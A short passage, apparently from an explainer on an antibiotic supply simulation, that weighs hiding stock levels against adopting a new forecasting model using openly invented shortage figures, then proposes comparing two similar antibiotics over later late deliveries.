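Given these invented results, hiding the stock level would be the better fix, since a new model barely helps. If the new model had produced 5 shortages instead of 41, switching to it would also have been worth considering.

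The wholesaler could then hide the stock level for one antibiotic, leave it visible for a similar one, and compare them over the next few late deliveries. If both still run out, the simulation is missing something, perhaps that clinic managers phone one another when a delivery is late and tell their agents to stock up.
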